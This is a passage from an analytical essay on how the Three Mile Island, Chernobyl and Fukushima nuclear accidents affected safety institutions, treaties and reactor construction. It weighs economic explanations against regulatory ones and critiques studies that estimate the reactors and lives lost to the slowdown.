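Neither convention sets a safety standard, requires inspections or makes a government compensate its neighbours. Every country that used Chernobyl's reactor design could have kept using it without violating either one. Like the hotline, the conventions fixed the communication failure that the emergency had exposed, and they required very little of the countries that signed. They are good evidence that prepared institutions can produce a treaty quickly, but they give little support to the idea that a disaster makes governments accept limits on a technology.

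### What Three Mile Island changed at home

Three Mile Island caused no significant harm abroad and exposed no gap in international law. Foreign governments sent observers and read the American reports, but did not ask for a treaty. The serious reforms took place inside the United States.

President Jimmy Carter announced an independent inquiry eight days after the accident. His staff kept people with strong views for or against nuclear power off the panel. John Kemeny, a mathematician and president of Dartmouth College, chaired it. The Kemeny Commission reported at the end of October 1979. It concluded that equipment faults would have caused only a minor incident if people had handled them properly, and that the industry and its regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), had paid far too little attention to how operators were trained and managed. A very similar fault had occurred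 in 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where an operator stopped the leak in time. Walker describes how neither the reactor's manufacturer nor the NRC passed on an effective warning.

The commission made 44 recommendations, and Carter's staff fully endorsed 38 of them. A proposal that the commission call for a moratorium on permits to build new reactors narrowly failed to win a majority of its members. The NRC had suspended new permits and licences on its own authority while it worked out what to change.

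Some of the reforms built on what already existed, as Kingdon's theory would predict. The NRC had begun stationing its own inspectors at plants in 1977, and after the Three Mile Island accident it extended this to every operating plant. It also installed direct telephone lines from each plant to its headquarters, after communications went very badly during the accident. When the NRC fined Three Mile Island's operator for violating its rules, the law limited the fine to $155,000 instead of $725,000. In 1980 Congress raised the maximum fine from $5,000 to $100,000 per violation, according to *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry*.

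One reform failed for lack of political support. Both the Kemeny Commission and the NRC's own inquiry recommended replacing the five NRC commissioners with a single head. Carter's advisers doubted this would help and knew that no important member of Congress wanted it. Carter instead only gave the chairman more power.

### Why reactor operators agreed to inspect one another

The industry's own response is harder to reconcile with the five conditions. Within two weeks of the accident, the chief executives of the nuclear utilities had formed a committee, and by December 1979 they had created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants. According to GAO, the US government's audit office, the Kemeny Commission had urged them to do something of the kind because it found that obeying the regulations was not enough. No suitable institution already existed, and the utilities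 had no history of working closely together until the accident persuaded them that they had a common interest. Officials later recalled that before the accident each utility had behaved like an "independent barony".

The oil spill commission studied INPO closely as a possible model for offshore drilling. INPO sends about 20 people to inspect each nuclear site every two years. Roughly a third are permanent INPO staff, a third are on loan from utilities for at least 18 months, and the rest are employees of other utilities who join for one visit. Each inspection takes five or six weeks, two of them on site.

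INPO then grades each site from 1, the best, to 5. It uses the grades for what one scholar cited by Walker called "management by embarrassment". Once a year its president gathers the chief executives in a private room and reads out everybody's grades. An executive whose plant has a 4 must explain it on the spot, in front of his peers. A 5 means a shutdown, but INPO had not given a 5 since the late 1980s. At dinner afterwards, INPO publicly congratulates only the plants with a 1.

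The industry's mutual insurer also charges lower premiums for plants with better grades, and it requires its members either to belong to INPO or to arrange equally thorough oversight. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) describes how INPO can put pressure on a stubborn member by going to its chief executive, then to its board, and finally by suspending it, which would make insurance harder to get. By then, INPO had never needed to suspend a member.

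Operators accepted all this mainly because they expected a serious accident at one plant to ruin them all. "We sink or swim together," the utility executive Michael Morris said, as quoted by Claims Journal (2010). Walker adds that operators also hoped policing themselves would keep the NRC out of their management. It also helped that INPO keeps its reports confidential and that utilities may not use them for commercial advantage, so an operator could admit mistakes without competitors exploiting them.

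INPO still had to earn its authority. Some members challenged it in its first five years, according to a presentation published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, and the industry responded by strengthening it. From December 1984 its inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where staff were sleeping on duty. The NRC eventually shut the plant down. INPO then condemned the utility's recovery plan so harshly that several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. Peer pressure could bring down a company's leaders, but at Peach Bottom it took years and the threat of government action.

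The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the industry's safety record, has questioned whether an organisation funded by utilities can judge them impartially. The individual grades are secret, so outsiders have trouble checking. The oil spill commission was largely convinced by INPO's record but insisted that such a body should supplement government regulation, not replace it. It also doubted that oil companies could copy INPO exactly, because they are more varied than utilities and guard more commercial secrets.

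Chernobyl created demand abroad for the INPO model, which the American nuclear industry had developed after the accident at Three Mile Island. In 1989 reactor operators around the world founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which adopted INPO's peer reviews and exchange of performance data. By then INPO had almost ten years of experience.

The sense of a shared fate is weaker among newer companies. Every US utility with a nuclear plant still belongs to INPO. But by April 2026, only one of the nine firms in a government pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers (Camacho 2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*). One company said it was too early to commit. Meanwhile, the head of the NRC was citing the industry's strong safety culture as a reason to cut government inspections.

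### Fukushima

In March 2011 a tsunami knocked out the cooling at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactor cores melted. The accident received the same top rating on the international scale as Chernobyl. That September the IAEA's members endorsed a nonbinding action plan that encouraged governments to reassess their reactors and invite foreign experts to review them.

Switzerland later sought a stronger measure by proposing an amendment to the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety. The amendment would have required countries to design new reactors to prevent long-term contamination outside the plant, and to upgrade old ones towards the same goal where they could. In February 2015 governments failed to agree on it and adopted a declaration with similar principles instead.

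By then there was an experienced institution, a known cause and a written proposal. But Fukushima did much less harm abroad than Chernobyl, because most of the airborne radioactive material blew out over the Pacific, so neighbouring governments had less reason to press for the amendment. It could also have been expensive for countries with many old reactors, whereas promising to report an accident costs almost nothing until one happens. A third explanation is that the treaties written after Chernobyl had already filled the most obvious gaps. All three explanations are plausible, and one case is not enough to tell how much each mattered.

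### Conditions read off the outcomes

Anyone who already knows that Chernobyl led to two treaties can find reasons why the time was ripe. The condition that governments' interests were aligned is the most vulnerable to this hindsight, because the easiest evidence for it is that the governments signed an agreement. If researchers rely on that evidence, the condition can't explain why they signed. Kingdon's theory has a similar weakness. Cairney and Zahariadis cite a count of 311 studies that applied it between 2000 and 2014, and attribute its popularity partly to language flexible enough to describe almost any case. They doubt that researchers can easily define its parts precisely enough to measure their effects.

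The objection is weaker against the other conditions. The IAEA was founded in 1957 and issued its guidelines in the two years before Chernobyl, and Swedish instruments recorded the fallout before anyone had proposed a treaty.

A fair test would start with disasters instead of agreements. Researchers could list every accident above a fixed level of harm in several industries, including accidents nobody now cites. People who did not know what followed each accident would score it on the five conditions, using only documents from before the accident or the first few weeks after it. The researchers could then see whether treaties were more common where more of the conditions held. They would also need to count treaties that no disaster prompted, such as the Antarctic Treaty. It would be better still to test predictions written down before the next disaster.

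The 1984 chemical leak at Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, nearly all in one city. No treaty followed within months. The chemical industry instead launched Responsible Care, a voluntary safety programme that relies largely on peer pressure and, by the oil spill commission's count, operates in 53 countries. The response looks more like the one to Three Mile Island than the one to Chernobyl, which suggests that a treaty depends more on whether harm crosses borders than on the scale of the disaster.

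Chernobyl might support this view less well if someone scored the conditions without knowing the outcome. In early May 1986 the Soviet government was still playing down the accident, and a scorer could reasonably have listed Moscow as the main obstacle to any agreement.

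## Whether the accidents stopped the building of reactors

The treaties after Chernobyl and the industry's inspections after Three Mile Island did not prevent anyone from building more reactors, but building slowed sharply, especially in the rich democracies. Researchers disagree about how much of this either accident caused, partly because they date the slowdown differently. Many people assume that the accidents were the reason. Leicester, Corbet and Bonaparte (2026), for example, write in *More countries are turning to nuclear power* that Chernobyl slowed nuclear development in Europe and elsewhere.

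### Four dates for one halt

In the United States a utility ordered a reactor, waited for a permit to build it, spent years building it and then needed a licence to run it. It could cancel at any point. The table follows these stages using the *Annual Energy Review 2003*, compiled by the US government's Energy Information Administration. The last column counts the reactors with a licence to operate at the end of each year.

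| Year | Orders | Construction permits | Cancellations | Operable reactors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 38 | 8 | 7 | 27 |
| 1973 | 42 | 14 | 0 | 42 |
| 1974 | 28 | 23 | 9 | 55 |
| 1975 | 4 | 9 | 13 | 57 |
| 1976 | 3 | 9 | 1 | 63 |
| 1977 | 4 | 15 | 10 | 67 |
| 1978 | 2 | 13 | 13 | 70 |
| 1979 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 69 |
| 1980 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 71 |
| 1981 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 75 |
| 1982 | 0 | 0 | 18 | 78 |
| 1983 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 81 |
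| 1984 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 87 |
| 1986 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 101 |
| 1990 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 112 |

Reactor orders peaked in 1973, construction permits in 1974 (equalling an earlier peak in 1968), cancellations in 1982 and operable reactors in 1990. Orders had almost stopped before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The permits suggest that the accident caused the halt, since the regulator issued 13 in 1978, two in 1979 and none after that. But the number of operable reactors kept rising through 1979 and did not level off until a few years after Chernobyl. *The Unseen Fallout* (2024), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, relies on the number of operable reactors and concludes that Three Mile Island "had very little effect on construction" while Chernobyl ended it.

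The American reactor fleet was going to stop growing around 1990 even without the Chernobyl accident. The Energy Information Administration reports that average building times rose from 7 years, for reactors with permits from 1965 to 1970, to 11 years, for those with permits from 1973 to 1977. Most of the plants that opened in the late 1980s had therefore been ordered in the early 1970s. When Chernobyl exploded, no American utility had ordered a reactor for more than seven years.

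Permits are misleading too, though less so. Utilities ordered 108 reactors in the three years from 1972 to 1974 and only 13 in the next four. In 1977 and 1978 the regulator was still working through the backlog from the boom. Permits stopped abruptly because the regulator suspended them after the accident, but with so few new orders they would have dwindled within several years anyway.

### The case that the industry was already failing

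The energy researchers Koomey and Hultman (2011) set out the economic explanation in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause…?* Their best-known figure is that about 40% of all cancelled American reactors were cancelled before 1979, which they repeated for the years 1960 to 2010 in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (Hultman and Koomey, 2013). The official series gives a similar share, with 53 of 124 cancellations before 1979. Koomey and Hultman add that utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered after 1973.

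Slowing demand for electricity has been regarded as one of the most important causes of the decline in reactor building. American electricity use grew by about 7% a year from around 1960 until the early 1970s, and utilities planned expecting that to continue. After the oil shocks of 1973 and 1979, growth fell to around 3% a year. Utilities usually aim for 15–20% more capacity than they need at peak demand. By 1975 that margin had reached 35%, and it stayed at 30% or more up to 1984. A utility with that much spare capacity had little reason to start a plant that would take a decade to build.

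Borrowing was also becoming expensive. US interest rates peaked at around 20% in 1980 and 1981, a heavy burden for projects that spend billions before they earn anything. The industry had added to its problems by scaling up before it had learned from its earlier plants, and by starting to build some reactors with as little as 10% of the design complete. The Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act of 1978 also let independent companies compete to supply power. Peter Bradford, whom Koomey and Hultman quote, argues that this moved the risk of cost overruns from utility customers to investors, who did not want it.

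Reactor costs had been climbing for years before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. *Light Water: How the Nuclear Dream Dissolved*, a respected history of the industry, came out in 1978. France, Germany and Britain also had delays and rising costs, without a similar accident. The Roosevelt Institute's *Can China Break Nuclear Power's Cost Curse* reports that American costs rose from $1–2 per watt of capacity in the early 1970s to $4–10 by the late 1980s, in 2020 dollars and before financing costs. Because these figures span the accident, they can't show how much of the rise it caused.

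Koomey and Hultman accept that the new safety rules after the accident raised costs and delayed reactors then under construction. Building times were longest for reactors begun in 1973 and 1974, possibly because those were far enough along by 1979 that the new rules meant tearing out finished work. But they think the other causes together mattered more than the accident for new orders.

The argument is very convincing about how the halt began but weaker on why it lasted. Demand was still growing and would eventually have used up the spare capacity, so utilities might have returned to nuclear power in the late 1980s if they had trusted the technology and the regulator. Koomey and Hultman argue that investors in competitive power markets would still have refused the risk. That is plausible but harder to demonstrate than a fall in orders from 42 to two.

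### The reactors that utilities abandoned half-built

Poberejsky and Gex (2024), in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, accept that the industry was in difficulty before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island (TMI) but think the accident did most of the damage. Their best evidence is about reactors abandoned during construction. Utilities had abandoned only three before the accident, but they abandoned 32 from 1980 to 1984. Of the 94 reactors under construction when the accident happened, utilities eventually finished 52 and abandoned 42.

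Total cancellations rose only slightly, from 46 in the five years before 1979 to 54 in the five years after it. But cancelling a reactor before construction starts costs a utility little, whereas abandoning one under construction means writing off whatever has already been spent on it. For utilities to abandon reactors they were already building, something must have made completion look much worse than it had in 1978.

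The accident may have contributed to the shift toward cancelling plants already under construction, because the new rules applied to unfinished plants. Interest rates of 20%, which arrived at almost the same time, may also have contributed. The age of the orders was another factor. Most of the reactors from the 1972–74 boom were still waiting for permits in the mid-1970s, so a utility that wanted to cut back could cancel those first. By 1980 most of the remaining reactors were under construction, and any further cuts had to come from them.

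Some of the reactor projects failed for plainly local reasons. The Washington Public Power Supply System, a group of public utilities, tried to build five reactors of three different designs on three sites, and the attempt ended in one of the largest municipal bond defaults in American history. Poberejsky and Gex themselves cite this case as a sign of the industry's immaturity. The 32 abandoned reactors are good evidence that something went badly wrong after 1979, but not all of them can be blamed on the accident at Three Mile Island.

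### A synthetic United States

To estimate the accident's total effect, Poberejsky and Gex use a synthetic control, a method that estimates what would have happened without an event by comparing a country with a weighted mix of similar countries. The computer looks for the mix that best matches the United States before 1979. If half of France plus half of Japan had followed the American path closely, for instance, that combination would stand in for an America without the accident. For each later year *t*, the estimated effect is

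effect(*t*) = US reactors(*t*) − [*w*₁ × country 1's reactors(*t*) + *w*₂ × country 2's reactors(*t*) + …]

where the weights *w* are fixed by the match before 1979. The method assumes that the mix would have gone on tracking the United States if the accident had not happened.

Poberejsky and Gex name France, Japan and the Soviet Union as the most notable of the countries that kept building reactors on trend and could therefore serve as comparisons. They warn that including Belgium, Spain and Sweden would distort the comparison, because these countries also cut back. Their reactor counts evidently include reactors still under construction, since only 71 were operable in 1980.

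| Year | Actual US reactors | Synthetic US reactors | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 78 | 49 | −29 |
| 1980 | 119 | 116 | −3 |
| 1990 | 114 | 199 | 85 |
| 2000 | 105 | 225 | 120 |
| 2010 | 105 | 295 | 190 |
| 2020 | 96 | 284 | 188 |

The paper's claim that the accident left the United States with about 200 fewer reactors comes from this comparison. The paper says the synthetic country closely tracks the real one before the accident, but the table contradicts this. The synthetic country was 29 reactors short in 1970 and had almost caught up by 1980, because it gained 67 reactors during the decade while the United States gained 41. The comparison countries were already building faster, so the synthetic total was on course to pass the real one even without the accident.

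The choice of countries adds to the problem. Leaving out Sweden makes sense if Three Mile Island caused the Swedish cutback, because including it would hide part of the accident's effect. But if Belgium or Spain stopped building because of slow demand and high costs, they are the countries the United States should be compared with. Dropping countries that stopped leaves a group that kept building, and any country that stopped will fall short of that group. France and the Soviet Union also had state-run electricity systems, which did not face American investors or the American power law of 1978. The Soviet Union had a far worse accident in 1986 and later dissolved.

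The size of the result is also suspicious. In the standard method, the weights add up to one, so the synthetic country is an average of real ones. No other country has ever had anything like 284 reactors, so the weights here must add up to much more than one. That total is more than four-fifths of the number of reactors that all other countries now operate together. The synthetic total also rises by 70 between 2000 and 2010, slightly more than in the 1970s. That rise probably reflects the building boom in Asia, which is weak evidence of what American utilities would have done.

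A simple check would be to rerun the calculation as if the accident had happened in 1974. If a large gap opened after that date too, the method would be detecting the collapse in orders and not the effect of the accident.

### Reactors three times as powerful

Poberejsky and Gex also claim that without the accident a new reactor would by now have a capacity of about 4,000 megawatts, compared with about 1,250 for one under construction today. About 70% of the American nuclear capacity they say was lost depends on this claim, and so do their highest estimates of the lives and money that more nuclear power would have saved.

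The claim is based on patent data. In one category, "obtaining energy from radioactive sources", the number of new patents fell from an average of 250 a year to around 30 in 1980 and stayed low for two decades. Across 65 years of data, each additional patent in this category was associated with almost 7 megawatts of extra capacity in the average new reactor. Poberejsky and Gex estimate how many patents are missing by comparing the category with other nuclear patents, then convert the missing patents into megawatts.

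But reactor size and this kind of patent both rose until the late 1970s and then stopped rising, so they would be correlated even if neither affected the other. Patents in the separate categories for nuclear reactors and nuclear power plants had no detectable relationship with reactor size. It would be odd if the research behind this kind of patent made reactors larger but research on reactors themselves did not. The fall in patents also came within about a year of the accident and in many countries at once, which is very fast for a decline in research. A change in how patent offices sorted applications could produce the same pattern.

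Poberejsky and Gex concede that the causal effect of patents on capacity is "incredibly difficult to model or estimate". Reactor size levelled off everywhere, including in countries that kept building for decades after 1979. If French and Japanese engineers did not get near 4,000 megawatts, there is little reason to think that American ones would have.

### Chernobyl and the democracies

Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024) argue in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, a paper still marked as preliminary, that Chernobyl slowed the building of reactors. They track the yearly change in the number of operating reactors in 34 countries with nuclear programmes. After Chernobyl, the average yearly gain fell by 0.30 reactors per country. It fell by 0.70 in the 15 countries that were solidly democratic in 1985 and did not fall in the other 19. When the calculation allows for each country's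 long-run trend, the falls are about 1.0 in the democracies and 0.3 elsewhere.

The contrast is striking, but reactor building in democracies also had more room to slow, because they had 294 of the world's 363 reactors in 1985 and had been adding them fastest. France, which had the most reactors of any democracy after the United States, already got most of its electricity from them by then and had fewer left to build.

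The design also lacks a comparison group of countries unaffected by Chernobyl. It compares the years before 1986 with the years after, so its estimate includes the effects of anything else that changed over that period. Because it counts finished reactors, it has the same problem with delays as the blog post, which was based on this paper. Makarin and colleagues extrapolate the earlier American trend and attribute 173 unbuilt US reactors to Chernobyl. Poberejsky and Gex attribute 188 to Three Mile Island. These are largely the same reactors, and according to the order books, utilities had stopped ordering them before either accident.

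Construction is a better measure than completion because it responds sooner. Csereklyei (2013), in *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy*, studied the capacity under construction in 31 countries from 1965 to 2009. She found that Chernobyl reduced construction worldwide, though the effect wore off in some regions after ten to thirty years, and that Three Mile Island had no such worldwide effect. She also notes that construction starts worldwide had been falling since 1977. She found no significant effect of interest rates, which is awkward for Koomey and Hultman, although a worldwide average could easily hide an effect in the United States. An earlier study by Matthew Fuhrmann, which she reviews, found that both accidents reduced building, so the statistical evidence on Three Mile Island's effect abroad is mixed.

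Individual countries' decisions are easier to trace to the accidents. A 1987 referendum led Italy to close all four of its nuclear plants. Finland stopped building reactors and did not start again until 2005. Sweden had voted after Three Mile Island to phase out nuclear power by 2010, and the political scientist Daniel Nohrstedt concluded that the referendum would not have happened without the accident. But Sweden then fueled new plants and built more, and it did not speed up the phase-out after Chernobyl.

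### Who made use of Chernobyl

Makarin and colleagues' more original argument is that the fossil fuel industry used the fear of Chernobyl against nuclear power, its competitor. In an earlier version of the study, *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, Qian (2023) reported that the slowdown was larger in democracies with large fossil fuel reserves. The 2024 version examines the politics behind this in the United States and Britain.

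For the United States, they matched campaign donations from fossil fuel companies with votes on nuclear bills in Congress from 1979 to 2014. They compared each politician's votes at different times, so that lifelong opponents of nuclear power would not distort the result. Before Chernobyl, donations were not associated with anti-nuclear voting. Afterwards, politicians voted against nuclear power more often when they had received more fossil fuel money, mainly in close votes. Donations from fossil fuel firms also rose relative to those from other firms, by about 40% in the election cycle of the accident and 49% over the following decade.

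The evidence on donations is weaker. Both increases are statistically significant only by the loosest of the usual standards. They came from more companies donating, since companies that already gave did not detectably give more. Oil prices also collapsed in 1986, which could have led oil companies to seek help from Congress for reasons unrelated to reactors.

The study of newspapers covers the three largest dailies in each state for six months before and after Chernobyl, and uses ChatGPT to sort their articles by attitude to nuclear power. Papers that had carried twice as much fossil fuel advertising before the accident published over 20% more anti-nuclear articles after it. The companies did not buy more advertisements after the accident, so if money influenced coverage, it did so because editors wanted to keep existing advertisers. But papers with many coal and oil advertisements probably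 also have readers who work in those industries, and the editors may have been writing for them.

In Britain, mining unions openly sponsored some Labour members of Parliament. Makarin and colleagues compared these MPs' speeches with those of other MPs from 1983 to 1989. After Chernobyl, each mining-sponsored MP gave 0.128 more anti-nuclear speeches a month than expected from the comparison. This increase is about six times the average MP's rate but amounts to only one extra speech every eight months. The same MPs did not talk more about hospitals, clean water or nuclear weapons, and MPs sponsored by other unions showed no such change, so a general concern for public safety is an unlikely explanation.

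However, the increase did not begin until 1987, as a general election approached. The miners had plenty of reason to attack nuclear power even without Chernobyl. They had lost an eleven-month strike in 1985, pits were closing, and the Conservative government saw nuclear power as a way to depend less on them. Parliament also rarely voted on nuclear questions, so the speeches show what the unions wanted but not what they achieved.

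The findings support the claim that an accident gives a technology's existing opponents and competitors a better argument. Lobbying after 1986 can't have ended American reactor orders, which had already stopped in 1978, but it could have made existing plants more expensive to run and discouraged utilities from ordering again.

### Why similar news had different effects

Three Mile Island changed American opinion of nuclear power. Before the accident, about 60% of the public supported building more nuclear plants and about 30% opposed it, according to polls that the sociologists Eugene Rosa and Riley Dunlap collected. Immediately afterwards, support and opposition were each at about 45%. Support recovered for a few months, then fell again, partly because the official inquiry's report brought a second wave of news coverage.

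The film *The China Syndrome* had given journalists a story to fit the accident into. *Time* wrote that the plant spokesman's statements sounded like lines from the film's script, and *Newsweek* illustrated its coverage with pictures from the film. The accident took up 40% of all evening television news in its first week. In a *New York Times* poll, 36% of respondents believed it could end in a mushroom cloud, which a power reactor cannot produce. The film probably made people more frightened that week, but nobody can separate its effect from that of the accident itself or of the officials who kept contradicting one another.

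Utilities placed their last orders in 1978, when supporters outnumbered opponents in the polls by about two to one. Public hostility therefore can't explain why orders stopped, though it may help explain why they didn't resume.

Ruud Koopmans and Jan Willem Duyvendak compared anti-nuclear movements in Western Europe and found that the public reaction to Chernobyl in each country was unrelated to how badly the radiation had affected it. Nuclear power had similar levels of public support in France and Germany, but the German movement largely succeeded in stopping new plants and the French movement failed. Germany's established parties were unreceptive to the movement at first, but it found a powerful ally in the new Green Party. The French movement had no comparable party behind it.

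The structure of government probably mattered as well. Germany's states have considerable powers, whereas in France the national government made the main decisions. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) finds that decentralised government makes nuclear plants more expensive in democratic countries, and that the effect grows as countries become more democratic. The effect on coal plants is smaller and does not grow with democracy. *Global Divergence in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (2022) links the autonomy of local governments to differences in how long reactors take to build. American utilities faced a similar difficulty because federal and state regulators each carried out their own reviews.

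France also had a stronger need for reactors because it had far less coal than Germany. Fuhrmann found that countries that produce little of their own energy are more likely to build nuclear plants. So the contrast does not prove that parties and institutions caused the two countries' policies to differ, though it does show that an accident has no fixed effect on policy.

Countries again responded differently after the Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011. Germany had recently decided to let its reactors run for longer, but it reversed that decision within three days of the accident and promised within three months to close them all by 2022, while France continued building a new reactor.

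### How much of the halt the accidents can carry

Neither accident caused the fall in American reactor orders from 42 in 1973 to two in 1978. That fall is the largest single change in the record, and slow demand and rising costs explain it well.

Three Mile Island most directly affected the reactors already under construction, and utilities abandoned 42 of these. Even if the accident had caused all 42 cancellations, which is very unlikely, they would account for less than a quarter of the 188 missing reactors in the synthetic control estimate. The rest would have required utilities to start ordering reactors again in the 1980s or later.

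A later revival suggests that high costs would have kept reactor orders low in the 1980s even without the accident at Three Mile Island. The Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2011* lists 18 applications for combined construction and operating licences between 2007 and 2009, almost thirty years after the accident. High costs were enough to stop most of these projects. Two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia opened after long delays, at a construction cost of more than $15 per watt. In 2017 two utilities in South Carolina abandoned another pair half-built because of delays and cost overruns.

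Poberejsky and Gex would reply that the costs were so high because the industry forgot how to build reactors during the long halt. This is probably partly true. But American costs were already rising fast in the 1970s, when the industry was building more reactors than ever, so lost experience cannot be the whole explanation.

Chernobyl had a clearer effect in parts of Europe. Without it, Italy would probably not have closed its plants in the late 1980s, and Finland might not have waited until 2005 to build again. Chernobyl may also have made a recovery in American reactor construction less likely. But worldwide construction starts had been falling for nine years before the explosion, and no study has convincingly separated Chernobyl's effect from that earlier decline.

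The accidents therefore account for less than half of the American halt in reactor building, and for a larger but very uneven share of the European halt. They probably did more to prolong the halt than to start it.

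## Whether the nuclear halt went too far, and whether it could be undone

Even if the accidents caused only part of the halt in reactor building, the halt may have done more harm than the accidents did. People who think so argue that countries without enough reactors burned coal, oil and gas instead, and that the air pollution killed far more people than any reactor has. The title of a Marginal Revolution post refers to Chernobyl's "Deadly Air Pollution Legacy". The pollution would not have to kill very many people to exceed WHO's upper projection of 4,000 eventual deaths from Chernobyl. By mid-2005 experts had directly attributed fewer than 50 deaths to the radiation.

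But the harm from reactors that were never built is evidence that the halt went too far only if fear of accidents kept utilities from building them. If slow growth in demand or high costs would have prevented construction anyway, restraint did not cause the harm.

### How a halt can outlast its reasons

In a regulatory ratchet, regulators add safety rules after each scare and seldom remove them. A regulator who drops a rule will take the blame if an accident follows, but will get no credit for cheaper electricity if nothing happens. Each rule may be sensible on its own, but nobody is responsible for checking whether the rules are sensible as a whole.

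The yearly cost of complying with the rules is fairly small. Makarin and colleagues cite an estimate of about $60 million a year for the average US nuclear plant, from the American Action Forum, a think tank that favours less regulation. That is about 0.4 cents for each kilowatt-hour the plant produces, compared with the roughly 16 cents that American households pay.

Rules do much more damage when they change during construction. A regulator usually cannot promise to keep the requirements fixed once a plant has its permit, because opponents can keep protesting until it opens. A study of construction costs by Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, cited by Makarin and colleagues, found that licensing, regulatory delays and compulsory changes to existing work all contributed significantly to rising costs.

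Politics can raise costs in the same way. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* finds that nuclear plants, but not coal plants, cost more to build in American states with more pro-environmental politics. In the 1970s many leading environmentalists openly preferred coal to nuclear power, at least as a "bridge fuel".

The industry also lost its skilled builders and suppliers during long gaps between projects. Poberejsky and Gex argue that recent American reactors were therefore in effect first attempts, which take longer and make lenders demand higher interest. The loss of skill seems to have been mainly in construction. American universities awarded about 104 doctorates a year in nuclear engineering and 85 in nuclear physics throughout the last quarter of the twentieth century. However, government money for nuclear research fell from nearly $6 billion in 1979 to about $0.5 billion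 by the late 1990s, in 2022 prices.

Finally, competitors profit from delay. Makarin and colleagues found that fossil fuel companies' campaign donations rose by about 145% relative to other firms' after Fukushima, a larger increase than after Chernobyl. This suggests that each new accident gives competitors another chance to prolong a halt.

### What six extra years of construction cost

Suppose that a reactor costs $2 billion in labour and materials, which is about what Makarin and colleagues report for recent Chinese ones. The utility borrows the money in equal yearly instalments over *T* years at an interest rate *r*, and repays nothing until the plant opens. On opening day it owes

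cost × ((1 + *r*)^*T* − 1) / (*rT*)

The formula adds up the instalments and the interest each has gathered since the end of the year in which the utility spent it. If construction takes six years, each instalment is $333 million. At 10% interest, the first grows to $537 million over five years, while the last gathers no interest. The table gives the total debt at three interest rates.

| Interest rate | Built in 6 years | Built in 12 years |
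|---|---|---|
| 5% | $2.3 billion | $2.7 billion |
| 10% | $2.6 billion | $3.6 billion |
| 20% | $3.3 billion | $6.6 billion |

At 10% interest, six more years add about $1 billion to the debt, even with no added equipment. The bottom row is an extreme case because American rates stayed that high only briefly.

The formula leaves out inflation, the power the utility has to buy elsewhere during the delay, and the direct cost of new rules, such as extra equipment, demolished work and crews waiting for instructions. Assuming even spending also understates the cost of a late rule change, which comes when most of the money has already been spent. A utility that spent the $2 billion in the first six years and then waited another six for permission to open would owe about $4.6 billion at 10% interest.

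The formula does not show who caused the delay, either. Utilities with surplus capacity may have been quite happy to build slowly.

### Counting the deaths

Makarin and colleagues estimate that the slowdown after Chernobyl led to the loss of 318 million years of life worldwide, including 141 million in the United States and 33 million in Britain. Using satellite measurements from 2001 to 2020, they found that haze over the nearest city fell by at least 15% after a nuclear plant began operating. They used a NASA formula to convert the change in haze into a change in fine-particle levels, and a University of Chicago index to convert that into a change in life expectancy. Multiplying the gain in life expectancy by the local population gave about 816,000 years of life saved per plant.

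They then multiplied this by 389 missing plants, a figure based on their finding that each of 34 countries gained 0.301 fewer reactors a year over the 38 years after Chernobyl.

They warn that the result "should not be interpreted literally", partly because the pollution data start fifteen years after the accident. Another reason for caution is that the 389 are reactors, while the pollution estimate is for whole plants, which often have more than one reactor. The United States had 93 reactors at 54 plants in 2023. At that ratio, the worldwide total would fall to about 185 million years. The life expectancy figures also assume that people breathe the cleaner air all their lives, but reactors added steadily over 38 years would have run for only 19 years on average.

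Poberejsky and Gex estimate that Three Mile Island led to 2.3 million premature deaths in the United States between 1979 and 2020. They start from their imagined American fleet, which has many more reactors and much larger new ones. They assume that total electricity use stays the same and that nuclear power replaces oil first, then coal, then gas. In that scenario, the country would have avoided about 55 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. They multiply that by 40 deaths per million tonnes, a rate they derive from the US Environmental Protection Agency's forecast for a proposed rule on power plants.

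Without the giant reactors, for which the evidence is very weak, their estimate drops to 1.23 million deaths. The death rate is also uncertain, because carbon dioxide is only a stand-in for the soot and sulphur that kill people, and gas plants emit a lot of carbon dioxide but very little soot. On the other hand, the coal plants of the 1980s were dirtier than those the agency was studying. Poberejsky and Gex also mention a European figure of 24.5 deaths per terawatt-hour of coal power, or about the same number per million tonnes of carbon dioxide. At that rate, 1.23 million deaths would become about 750,000.

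The two studies assume similar numbers of missing American reactors, but their estimates are far apart. If each death means ten lost years of life, 141 million lost years would mean about 14 million deaths, over eleven times the 1.23 million. The missing reactors would then account for around 370,000 deaths a year, or roughly 15% of all deaths in the United States, so the lower estimate is much more believable.

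Even the lower estimate is based on the assumption that the accident caused the entire shortfall. If the accident was responsible only for the 42 reactors that utilities abandoned during construction, its proportional share of the deaths would be between about 170,000 and 275,000. This calculation is crude and probably overstates the accident's influence, but even a tenth of the result would be several times Chernobyl's projected death toll.

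All these estimates assume that the extra reactors would have replaced fossil fuel. Qian provides some evidence for this, reporting that nuclear capacity reduces both coal-fired generation and air pollution. But American utilities had surplus capacity at the time, so some of the extra reactors might have produced unneeded electricity. Abundant power might also have encouraged people to use more of it. And even without more reactors, governments could have prevented many of the deaths by making coal plants filter their smoke.

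### Germany and Japan switch off working reactors

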